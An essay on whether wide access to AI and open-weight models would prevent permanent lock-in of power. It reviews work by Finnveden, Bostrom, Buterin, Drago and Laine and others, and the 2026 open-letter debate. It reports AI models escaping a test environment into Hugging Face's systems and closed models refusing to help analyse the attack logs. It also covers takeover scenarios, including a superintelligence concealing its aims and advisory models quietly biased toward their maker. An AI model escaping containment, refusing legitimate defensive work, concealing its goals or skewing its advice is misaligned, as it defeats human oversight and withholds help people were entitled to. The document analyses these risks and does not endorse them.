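# Would Wide Access to AI Prevent Permanent Lock-in?

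## What lock-in means and what it takes for AI to be widely held

Lock-in is a lasting narrowing of the possible long-run futures, after which some important feature of the world, such as who rules it or by what values, is very unlikely to change. So far, political orders have eventually ended because rulers died, armies changed sides, neighbours invaded or new technologies upset old arrangements. Some researchers think advanced artificial intelligence could remove most of these causes, allowing one government, company or small group to make its rule or its values permanent.

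Wide access to AI is one proposed protection against lock-in. Its supporters hope that cheap, freely copied AI would preserve enough independent actors, meaning people and organisations that can refuse, resist or compete without a would-be ruler's permission. Some critics say wide access would cause disorder and fear that would speed up central control. Others think it would barely change who holds power.

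### The definition

The most careful definition of lock-in comes from *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023). The philosopher William MacAskill calls it the best he knows in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A feature of the world is locked in at a given moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial probability afterwards. Human extinction counts as lock-in, but *AGI and Lock-in* is most concerned with global value lock-in, where many different values might still win over the powerful beforehand, and afterwards every powerful actor holds values from a much smaller set and is very unlikely to adopt any others. Lock-in need not last forever, but the paper reserves the term for something that lasts at least millions of years.

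The definition uses probability because "impossible to change" would exclude some central cases. For example, if a dictator could free everyone tomorrow but never will, change is still technically possible. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) defines lock-in by whether anyone could still make a change, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid that wording because it requires deciding whose options count. However, nobody can say exactly how much uncertainty is "notable" under their definition. It also does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze society from the settled view of people who have thought for centuries and are unlikely to change their minds.

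Lock-in can be good or bad. Locking in bad values could be a catastrophe on the scale of extinction, but many people would welcome making basic human rights permanent, and some stability may be needed to keep worse values from taking hold later. An institution could in principle resist every source of change except the ones it endorses, such as voting or moral reflection.

### How AI could make a regime permanent

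The argument assumes that someone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define as AI that can perform every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The argument does not require superhuman AI, and it does not imply that lock-in would be possible as soon as AGI arrives.

Lock-in first requires that the values survive. Writing keeps only a thin record of what people thought, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma that a new technology has created. An AI system that had spent a long time learning a group's aims could give an answer in cases the group never considered. (So could a computer emulation of a human brain, if anyone manages to make one.) Because such a system is digital, error correction can keep it intact. The simplest method is to store several copies and go by the majority. Suppose each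 copy of a single bit has a 1% chance of corruption over some period, independently of the others. With three copies, the majority is wrong about 3 times in 10,000. With five, it is wrong about once in 100,000, and the chance keeps falling exponentially with the number of copies. Protecting a calculation is harder than protecting a record but still manageable, since a calculation of *w* steps needs a number of steps proportional to *w* log *w* with error correction. The weak point is the assumption of independence, since a meteor that hits a computer damages all its bits together. The copies therefore have to be far apart, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

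Even a perfectly preserved constitution has to be enforced. Rulers have always relied on soldiers, police and officials, who have wishes of their own, and a coup can succeed when enough of them join it or stand aside. AGI could do their work instead. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a leader with loyal automated armies and bureaucracies can rely on a much smaller coalition of supporters.

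The argument here depends on the alignment problem, the unsolved problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a regime seeking permanence would face an easier version of it. Its AI systems would need only human-level ability and values close to those of the founders. They could also be slow and expensive, because a regime without rivals could forbid faster ones. If even this version proves too hard, Finnveden et al. expect misaligned AI systems to end up in charge, rather than a return to ordinary politics.

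A loyal system must also keep learning about the world, and learning might change its goals. To guard against this, a regime could restart several unaltered copies of the original system whenever a hard case comes up, brief them in different ways, and compare their verdicts. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could ask the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they meant. A regime that still feared drift could halt philosophical inquiry, or stop technological progress altogether.

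That leaves outsiders. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years and fell to foreign armies, and more obedient officials would not obviously have saved it. So the last part of the argument supposes a dominant institution, an organisation with uncontested economic and military superiority over everyone else. Such an institution could make loyal AI systems in numbers far greater than the human population, and could afford to watch anyone who might threaten it. At the extreme it could assign one AI system to each person. The authors put the rental price of hardware with roughly the processing power of a human brain at about $10 an hour in 2022, and expected it to fall a long way. They doubt that a dominant institution would need to go so far. It might need only enough surveillance to stop others from

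- building weapons of mass destruction,
- building a competing institution of similar economic or military strength, or
- leaving its domain by settling uninhabited parts of space.

Any civilisation that wants to avoid destruction may have to control weapons of mass destruction. Some of the systems needed for lock-in could therefore exist before anyone tries to lock anything in.

The paper treats its claims about storage and about suppressing challengers as solid. It is less certain that AI systems could stay loyal indefinitely, because it finds no credible objection but cannot identify and rule out every source of drift. It is most confident that a society could last millions of years on Earth if it were willing to stagnate. The economist Robin Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, objects that even a power that dominated Earth would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion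 years, so "forever" is not at issue. This is a fair correction to the word "permanent", but it would not help people living under such a power before then. A more practical doubt concerns cybersecurity, which the paper itself names as its main uncertainty about weapons. A highly centralised world might be vulnerable to a hack that a decentralised one would survive.

All of this concerns whether such an institution could be built. *AGI and Lock-in* touches only briefly on whether anyone would want to build one, and puts no probability on it. MacAskill goes further and thinks it "reasonably likely" that events within the lifetimes of people now alive will shape the very long run. One of his reasons is that rulers can extend their power in stages. Leaders who are secure for ten years can use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty, which he calls reaching "lock-in escape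 velocity". If he is right, a consolidator (a person, company or government trying to gain lasting control) needs a lead and some time, and can acquire the other means of lock-in later.

### The condition that wide access is supposed to break

Diffusion, the spread of AI capabilities to many holders, might prevent uncontested dominance. If several actors could each build forces comparable to the consolidator's, or could deter an attack on themselves, nobody could suppress all the others. But diffusion does not make digital storage less reliable or automated police less obedient. If anything, it gives more regimes the means to have reliable storage and obedient police.

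This would not rule out every kind of lock-in. The strongest claim in *AGI and Lock-in* assumes that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up and arm the institution, and a world with many capable actors could still make such an agreement. Several powers could also make a settlement among themselves permanent without any single ruler, through treaties that AI systems enforce or defences that no attacker can overcome. Diffusion helps against an actor who tries to consolidate power against the will of others, provided that those others hold something that gives them real power to resist.

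### Weights, training and hosting

Whether they do depends on what it means to "have" AI. A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. A file of these weights and ordinary software to run it are enough to use the model.

Developers set the weights through training. They feed the network enormous quantities of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. The first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Post-training then refines the model for particular purposes, using less computing power but a great deal of human labour. Running the finished model is called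 inference. When someone asks for a holiday itinerary, for example, a computer runs the request through the weights to produce one. Inference also takes computing power, and newer models that work through a problem in written steps before answering need more of it. The chips, data centres and electricity used for training and inference are usually called compute.

Most users never possess a model. They have hosted access, which means the weights stay on the provider's computers and users send requests through an app or a programming interface. The provider can monitor those requests, alter the model or close the account. Anthropic offers its Claude models only in this way. Anyone can download, run and change an open-weight model. In the lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026), a researcher who builds such models, counts Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 among this year's important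 releases. He keeps the term "open source" for models whose developers also publish the training data and code, which far fewer do. Some open-weight licences carry conditions. Moonshot requires a separate agreement from companies that sell inference on Kimi K3 once they pass $20 million. But even if websites take a model down, anyone who has saved a copy can keep running it, and can remove the safeguards if they know how.

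A downloaded model is also of little use to someone who cannot run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the release of a model from real access to it. In early 2025, running Llama 3.1 405B, then one of the strongest open-weight models, on one's own premises took at least eight high-end chips, which cost about $200,000, not including servers. Small models could run on a personal computer. Many people who want a large one run their own copy on rented cloud computers, but the owners of those computers can refuse to rent to them.

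### Four things that "access" can mean

Talk of "democratising AI" tends to hide these differences. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) found that people used the phrase for wider use of AI, wider participation in developing it, wider sharing of its profits, and public control over decisions about it, and that these aims sometimes conflict. For the question of dominance, it is more useful to ask whether a person or organisation can use a model, modify it, build its successor, or block someone else who has it.

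Use is by far the most common form of access. A tenant who asks a chatbot to draft a complaint to the landlord has this kind of access, and in February the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the number of people who had it at almost a billion. They do benefit, but with a hosted model the benefit lasts only as long as the provider allows. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) describes this arrangement as a lease under which the owner keeps control. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, likewise distinguishes spreading use from spreading control.

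A clinic that retrains an open-weight model on its own machines, to write medical notes in its own format, has the ability to modify it. Some providers also let customers adjust hosted models, though again by permission. *AI Narrative Breakdown* gives little weight even to downloadable models, because users still lack the other ingredients for making one. That seems too sweeping, since the clinic has a modest form of independence: its copy keeps working if the developer goes bankrupt, changes its terms or falls under the control of a hostile government.

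The critics are right, however, that the clinic cannot make the next model. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Outsiders have built their own models, but keeping up with the frontier, the most capable models in existence, is harder. More than 1,000 volunteers, with money from the French government, spent a year making BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. A cheap shortcut is distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of a stronger one, sometimes with as few as 1,000 examples. But distillation requires a stronger model to copy, so it cannot by itself advance the frontier, and people who can only distil depend on others to build those stronger models.

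Blocking is easy to overlook because it does not look like access. An email service blocks when its AI filter catches a fraudulent message, perhaps one that another AI system wrote, before a customer sees it. A state that could shoot down a consolidator's drones or deny it chips would be blocking on a larger scale, and might not need the better model to do so. With hosted AI, the provider can cut off its customers, but they have no comparable power over the provider.

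Some of these abilities can spread much more widely than others. Billions of people could use AI, and thousands of organisations could modify it, while three or four companies build every new model and one government can shut any of them down. Whether wide access protects against lock-in therefore depends on which of these abilities must be widespread, and among how many actors, for dominance to stay contested.

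## The case that wide access keeps enough rivals alive

### Cheap weapons and expensive ones

The case for wide access draws on an old idea about weapons. George Orwell complained in *You and the Atom Bomb*, an essay for the magazine *Tribune* in October 1945, that newspapers had barely asked how hard the bomb was to make, which he thought would decide who held power. He argued that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He therefore counted tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones.

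Orwell's main example was the gun. Almost any country could make muskets, and he credited them with the success of the American and French revolutions. The later breech-loading rifle was more complicated, but scores of countries could produce it and it was easy to smuggle, so Boers, Moroccans and even Tibetans could fight for their independence, sometimes successfully. After that, he thought, every advance in military technology favoured the state over the individual and industrial countries over the rest. By his count, five states could wage war on a grand scale in 1939 and only three in 1945. Because the bomb required an enormous industrial effort, he expected two or three superstates to hold it, avoid using it on each other, and threaten only people who could not retaliate. He thought the result might be an age "as horribly stable as the slave empires of antiquity".

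The historical record for this rule is open to dispute, and Orwell himself allowed for exceptions. He said a simple weapon helps the weak only until someone finds a way to counter it. He also thought that a bomb as cheap as a bicycle might have ended the centralised police state, or might have plunged the world back into barbarism. Having several rivals may also not be enough. None of the superstates he described can conquer the others, yet their subjects remain powerless. Wide access would help those subjects only if it reached them as well as rival governments.

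AI falls partly on each side of Orwell's division, because training a leading model is a project on the scale of building a battleship, but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. Supporters of open weights hope the ease of copying will matter more than the expense of training.

### Why leaders pull away, and what holds them back

Vitalik Buterin's essay *Balance of power* (December 2025) begins its account of how dominance develops with economies of scale. If one organisation is twice the size of another and makes more than twice as much progress, it will be more than twice the other's size next year, and its advantage will keep compounding. On this logic, a single company or country should have taken over long ago.

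Buterin gives two reasons why this has not happened. The first is that large organisations are clumsy and full of internal conflict. The second is that knowledge spreads from those in the lead, which helps those behind them advance too. Employees take their skills to new jobs, poorer countries learn from richer ones through trade, and competitors take products apart to see how they work.

He worries that modern products have weakened that pull. In the past, a company that sold a machine also gave the buyer a chance to open, repair and copy it. A company that offers software over the internet can serve a billion people without giving any of them that chance. A hosted AI model is an especially clear example of a product that can spread widely while the company keeps control of it.

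He proposes forcing more diffusion. Governments can require it, and he cites the European Union's rule that devices share a USB-C charging port and bans on the non-compete agreements that stop employees from taking their know-how to a rival. Others can force it through what the writer Cory Doctorow calls adversarial interoperability, which is making a product that works with an existing one without its maker's permission, such as an independent app for reading a social network. Distilling a hosted model against its provider's wishes is arguably the nearest equivalent in AI.

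A small model shows why the strength of diffusion matters so much. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let *L* be the leader's capability, which grows at a rate *g* per year. The follower's capability *F* grows at a slower rate *h* through the follower's own efforts, and the follower also gains a share *d* of the gap each year by copying and learning from the leader:

*L*′ = *gL*  
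*F*′ = *hF* + *d*(*L* − *F*)

If *r* is the ratio *F*/*L*, these equations give *r*′ = *d* − (*d* + *g* − *h*)*r*. The ratio stops changing when the right-hand side is zero, so it settles at

*r* = *d* / (*d* + *g* − *h*).

Suppose the leader's own growth rate is 0.6 higher than the follower's, so *g* − *h* = 0.6. If *d* is also 0.6, the ratio settles at one half, so the follower never catches up but stays at half the leader's level. If *d* is zero, the ratio halves about every 14 months. Holding the follower at 90% of the leader's level would take much more diffusion, with *d* at 5.4. And if the leader doubled its growth advantage to 1.2, perhaps by automating its own research, a follower with *d* = 0.6 would fall from one half of the leader's level to one third.

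A steady ratio also means a steady delay. If the leader's capability grows by a factor of about 2.7 a year (*g* = 1), a follower at half its level is always about eight months behind. The absolute gap still grows every year, and the model doesn't show whether a follower with half the leader's capability could resist the leader. Two followers at that level could match the leader if they combined their strength, but they might not. The model also keeps *g* − *h* fixed, which helps the followers, because economies of scale would tend to increase the leader's advantage as the others fell behind.

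### Keeping people worth bargaining with

A balance between companies or countries would do little for people whose own rulers no longer needed them. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that powerful organisations look after ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in taxes or profits, and they can threaten their rulers' hold on power by voting or revolting. AI that can replace human labour would remove the first reason and weaken the second. Anyone who owned a lot of capital when that happened could keep their advantage permanently, because money would buy superhuman labour and nobody could rise through talent any more.

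The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency for people in countries rich in oil or minerals to be poorer and worse governed than their country's wealth would suggest. A government that lives off oil has little financial reason to educate its citizens. But outcomes vary widely. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each earned slightly over $8,000 per person from natural resources. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to how much the rulers feared revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would survive AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones, and they think democracy is probably necessary for avoiding the curse.

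They therefore want to spread AI in forms that keep people economically useful for as long as possible. These include tools that need a human to direct them, models that a small business can adapt to its own knowledge, and affordable home hardware. Open weights matter here mainly because of price. An AI worker that costs $20,000 a year is a bargain for a company replacing an employee but too expensive for most individuals, and free competing models would make that price hard to sustain. Later, when human labour is worth little, each person would own AI systems that act on their behalf and earn them an income.

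Unlike Orwell's argument about rifles and Buterin's about followers, this one includes a reason for rulers to invest in their subjects during peacetime. Drago and Laine say that augmenting human workers is not a permanent fix, and they mainly hope it will give people time to acquire property, skills and better institutions. They expected it to last at least a few years, partly because the trend they cited in 2025 implied that AI would not be able to complete month-long software tasks with 80% accuracy for almost seven years. They added that breakthroughs would very likely shorten that time.

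Drago and Laine also acknowledge that richer rivals can always buy something better than cheap AI. Whether that matters depends on the returns to extra intelligence. In quantitative finance, or a race to a discovery, a slightly better system may take everything, but a much better system may gain little where success depends on a particular piece of information or a slow physical process. Drago and Laine know of no general argument for either pattern. This seems to me the weakest point in the case for diffusion, because a follower at half the leader's level could be a serious rival in one field and irrelevant in another.

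### Bostrom's mixed verdict on openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early academic version of the argument in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). By openness he mostly meant the prompt publication of source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in compute and data, so more of them stay close to the frontier and any one of them is less likely to monopolise the benefits. Elon Musk gave much the same reason for co-founding OpenAI, saying that the best defence against misuse of AI was to put it in as many hands as possible.

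Bostrom distinguishes a small group capturing the future from the rise of a singleton, his word for a world order with one coordinated decision-making agency at the top. A democratic world government would be a singleton without being a capture. He thinks openness makes both less likely, but he welcomes only the lower risk of capture. Without a singleton, the world may be unable to stop one of its many powers from releasing, for example, an engineered organism that is cheap to make and very expensive to defend against. An essay for the policy institute Chatham House cites Bostrom on the danger of monopoly and concludes that decentralising AI should be a policy goal in itself. But Bostrom himself judged the net political effect of openness to be negative from the standpoint of minimising existential risk.

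He also worried that the close competition that prevents dominance would make it harder for any developer to stop and make its system safe. Suppose a developer needs six months after finishing a powerful system to make it controllable. It can take that time if it has a comfortable lead, but with a dozen competitors just behind, it would have to give up the lead to someone less careful. Having more competitors also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

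Openness could even help a small group to take over. In a closed world, each team has to make every discovery itself, which gives large teams a more than proportional advantage. In an open one, the winner might be whoever adds the last missing idea to shared knowledge, and a small team has a fair chance of doing that. If enough hardware were already available for the idea to have an immediate effect, openness would make such a takeover more likely. If compute is the bottleneck instead, influence over AI will depend on existing wealth and political power. Bostrom thought a monopoly on compute less likely than a monopoly on a breakthrough, but avoiding a monopoly is a much more modest hope than giving everyone a share.

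Later events support his point that a developer that can switch from open to closed when the stakes rise has not promised to share anything. OpenAI was open at first, but by February 2023, as Chatham House records, it had written that "we were wrong in our original thinking about openness". In August 2025 it released an open-weight model, GPT-OSS, two days before the stronger GPT-5, which it kept closed. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) describes this as a growing consensus among American developers, who release open models behind the frontier and keep those at the frontier closed. The commentary warns of "digital feudalism", in which workers and small businesses must rent their tools from a handful of companies. It also concedes that only a few firms may be able to afford frontier models, and that those firms may share them only for a time.

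### The July 2026 open letter

Companies have since taken up part of this case. On July 24, 2026, Nvidia published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. American officials were then debating how to respond to strong Chinese open-weight models, and the signatories urged them not to restrict such models prematurely. By August 3, Microsoft's copy listed more than 270 companies and organisations, including Google, OpenAI, Amazon and SpaceX. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) credits Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, with leading the effort, while *Open letters about AI development* (2026), by the programmer Simon Willison, says Microsoft shepherded it. Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign.

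The signatories argue that open weights create competition among model developers, chip makers, cloud companies and application builders, which prevents the gains from AI from concentrating in a few hands. Customers can run an open model wherever they like, so they don't have to depend on one supplier. If there were only a few closed models, they say, each would be a single point of failure. The signatories also defend distillation as an ordinary technique and ask the government to widen access to compute for startups and researchers.

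Two events that summer support the point about dependence. US export controls forced Anthropic to take its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reports that commercial closed models refused on security grounds to help Hugging Face analyse the attack logs, so it used open models, which it could run itself without asking permission.

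Similar evidence suggests that many people can modify open models. By August 2025, according to AI Frontiers, developers had shared more than 160,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 38,000 of Mistral's models. But all of these derivatives were based on models from three companies, so they are weaker evidence that many people can build a successor.

The signatories also had money at stake. Nvidia benefits from almost any new model that needs chips, and software companies benefit when models get cheaper. It is harder to explain why OpenAI and Google signed, since both sell mostly closed models, but signing required little of them because the letter does not commit anyone to release anything. Anthropic had the opposite interest. It sells closed models and was preparing to list its shares, and some critics accused it of trying to protect its business. I think the letter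 is good evidence of what the industry wants but weak evidence about lock-in, which it discusses only as customers' dependence on a single provider.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied three days later in a statement that Anthropic published. He denied ever seeking a ban and accepted that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. He disputed the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build a stronger model and use it to achieve permanent military superiority. Such a government might train the model in secret and give it only to its army and security services. Opening other developers' weights would not prevent that.

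This objection is serious for the letter but less so for Buterin, who wants diffusion to reach what the leader is holding back. He and Amodei would still disagree about the means. Amodei wants to stop industrial-scale distillation because it can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of American ones. In terms of the model above, he wants a lower *d* when the follower is an authoritarian state.

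### What the case has to assume

Wide access can keep dominance contested only if several things remain at least roughly true for as long as someone might gain a decisive lead:

- The gap between the leader and everyone else stays small in the areas that decide conflicts. A follower that does well on office work but cannot defend its computers or its territory is not much of a rival.
- Enough holders have the compute to run what they download, and to run it on a useful scale. One copy of a model does not balance a million copies of the same model.
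- The holders are independent of each other and of the leader. Bostrom pointed out that openness may lead developers to build on the same code, so that their systems share the same flaws.
- Society can tolerate the harm that some holders will do. Buterin's answer is d/acc, a programme to speed up defensive technologies, and Drago and Laine likewise want to prevent catastrophes partly because fear of them creates demands for central control.
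- Nobody can withdraw the access. A saved file survives its developer's change of mind, but its owner still needs chips and electricity, and also needs somebody to keep releasing new models as the old ones fall behind.

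## The case that wide access drives power to the centre

Supporters of wide access have to assume that society can tolerate the harm some holders of AI will do. If it cannot, wide access might lead to the central control it was supposed to prevent, even if nobody sets out to become a dictator. Governments might impose that control to avert a disaster, or in a panic after one. Or a government might fear its closest rivals so much that it merges all its country's AI projects into one.

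### Policing everyone before a disaster

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck, and that nobody can uninvent a technology.

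His main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. He asks what would have happened if a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough. Secrecy would have failed, because any inventive physics student could eventually have rediscovered the method. After bombs had destroyed the first cities, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, raided homes, paid informants and executed offenders on the spot. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario, and in the pessimistic one law and order collapse.

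The hypothesis says that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

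- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom describes four ways in which a technology could exploit these weaknesses.

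| Type | What goes wrong | Example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Home-made nuclear bombs | Preventive policing, in every country |
| 2a | A few powerful actors gain a strong incentive to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that the victim cannot answer | Global governance |
| 2b | Huge numbers of people gain from acts that each do slight harm | A much worse form of global warming | Global governance, sometimes with policing |
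| 0 | A technology that seems worth using has a hidden, catastrophic flaw | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, if everyone with access shares it |

Wide access to AI matters most for Type 1, because it could give many people expertise that few now have. The more damage a weapon does, the harder it can be to make and still pose this kind of threat. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions, a single success would be enough to devastate civilisation.

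Milder measures would not stop such a pathogen. Threats of punishment do not deter people who are willing to die, and censorship fails if others can rediscover the idea. Reducing the number of would-be destroyers also helps little. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this "apocalyptic residual", which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. The number needed to devastate civilisation with some future technology could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude. Halving the residual changes the outcome only if that threshold falls between the old number and the new one. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of two covers about 10% of a range of three orders of magnitude and 5% of a range of six, so Bostrom suggests that halving the residual might cut the risk by 5% or 10%.

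That leaves surveillance good enough to catch nearly every attempt. In Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI software checks the recordings, and human officers investigate anything suspicious. At about $140 per person a year, it would cost less than 1% of world output. But the fatal attack could still come from a single state that refused to watch its citizens, so the world would also need an authority able to compel every state. Bostrom notes that, as far as this argument goes, one dominant superpower could be that authority.

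The argument concerns what safety would require if the hypothesis is true, not what governments will do. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question and gives no overall verdict on surveillance or world government. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and points to the dangers of relying too much on governance. Bostrom's own history of the Cold War also counts against the expectation that danger will produce central control. Both superpowers knew that a nuclear war could start at any time, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament and no world authority.

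The forum post *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* predicts more specifically that the American and Chinese governments will nationalise the first laboratories to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Because training gets cheaper every year, governments that waited would have to police more and more people. The two states would therefore have good reason to act early, take over the AI supply chain and permanently keep everyone else from building dangerous systems. Ordinary people could still use AI once the authorities had restricted its dangerous abilities.

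This prediction depends on attack being much cheaper than defence. The author thinks a single weapon of that kind would be enough to defeat d/acc, since defenders must prepare for every threat while an attacker can release two pandemics at once. A commenter agrees that such weapons may be cheap but draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that ordinary people gained political power when a peasant with a gun could kill a knight, and will keep it only if they can still hurt the powerful. This is close to Orwell's view of the rifle, but a rifle in the wrong hands does not endanger the whole population. The commenter's argument works for weapons that threaten rulers in particular, but is much less persuasive for pandemics.

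A state might also be unable to build the necessary controls in time. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* (February 2026) argues that worldwide surveillance is the only defence anyone has proposed against the misuse of open models, and questions whether one country could impose it on the others, even with superintelligence. The post quotes a reply from Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027* and thinks an "army of superintelligences" would probably discover any terrorists using an older open model. If Kokotajlo is right, power concentrates mainly because of the leader's head start, and open models contribute little.

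Fear alone could lead governments to adopt such controls. Bostrom sees a case for building the surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, because a blogger might turn a published laboratory result into a recipe for mass destruction within days. He admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", but thinks a system built carefully in calm times might be safer than one built in a crisis. If no defence against a weapon is possible, the control would also have no natural end, because the danger would last for as long as anyone could rediscover how to make the weapon. The case for making control worldwide and permanent is therefore stronger when the aim is prevention than when governments are responding to one attack, but only if someone finds a weapon that is cheap, catastrophic and impossible to defend against.

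### Tolerating open weights until the first disaster

The writer Scott Alexander expects governments to show much less foresight. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he predicts that they will tolerate open-weight models until a first "foreshock", then panic and ban them. He bases this on reactions to the September 11 attacks, COVID and this July's break-in at Hugging Face. Before a disaster, he says, people resent even small sacrifices to prepare for it, and afterwards they resent any call for restraint.

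He thinks hacking is the most likely trigger. Criminals with open models might do billions of dollars in damage, but the government would step in long before the internet collapsed. Bioterrorism frightens him more. He takes some comfort from Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist incidents, where the median attack by a non-state group killed no one. AI should also make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. An anthrax mailing campaign that would once have killed one person might then kill two, and he thinks even that would be enough to cause a ban.

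Alexander raises the best objection. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that the danger might go from small to enormous before anyone attempts an attack that could serve as a warning. The chance of this depends on how fast AI improves. Going from twice as effective to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. In an invented example where attacks occur at random about once a year, the chance of no attack in that time would be 5% if each doubling took four months, and 47% if each took one month. Alexander replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone would get people's attention.

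Some supporters of open weights suspect that people in AI safety, Alexander's own circle, want a ban. He is neutral, and gives several reasons for not seeking one now. The coalition behind open weights is strong, so a campaign against it would use up the safety movement's goodwill and still fail. He would rather save that goodwill for the danger of a superintelligent AI taking over, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready, and there might be no smaller disaster beforehand to serve as a warning. He also expects closed models to stay about six months ahead, which would give their developers some time to warn others and prepare. And he thinks open weights could decide whether people live as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs", so their supporters deserve a chance to show that defenders can cope.

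Alexander's prediction depends on some real harm occurring, though not a catastrophe. The resulting ban would be a fairly small step towards dominance, because several companies would still compete to sell closed models and a later government could repeal it. An American ban also would not bind China, where the best open models come from, or erase the copies that people already have. But if he is right, the protection that open weights offer could disappear after the first emergency, just when someone trying to consolidate power has the best excuse to demand more.

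Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the United States has so far not imposed a blanket ban on these models. However, wider controls might come without a foreshock. Wilkins (2026) describes a draft bill in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* under which a new federal department would decide who may develop advanced AI.

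### Merging projects to stay ahead of a rival

Competition could centralise power even if nobody misuses AI. *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025), an article for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, illustrates this with a fictional scenario. In 2029 an American company called Apex AI builds a system that can do AI research as well as human scientists, which greatly speeds up the company's progress. Competitors in America and China are only months behind. The American government fears that China will use its larger industrial base to overtake America, so it places all the country's AI development under a classified Oversight Council of officials and company executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

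By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue, and the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and its rival Paradox that would give the combined company 60% of the computing power for American AI. The council's economic models predict that blocking it would let China win, and the proposal fails. These models run on Apex technology that is subtly biased towards Apex, and less advanced AI systems cannot detect the bias. Citizens can ask their own AI advisers about the merger, but most of those are weaker Apex or Paradox models, which defend it. By 2035 the executives could take over the council openly, but they do not need to.

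In this story, the competitors merge without a terrorist attack to prompt them, because they are closely matched and fear losing. This challenges the assumption that a small gap between leader and follower always keeps power dispersed. Citizens can use AI too, but they cannot block anyone with it.

Even so, the scenario is weak evidence against open weights. The rivals the government fears are other frontier developers, and a hostile state could catch up through its own research even if nobody published a model. A government might also nationalise a company because it was too far ahead of everyone else. Hadshar lists sharing the best AI widely, whenever it is safe, as one possible remedy for concentrated power.

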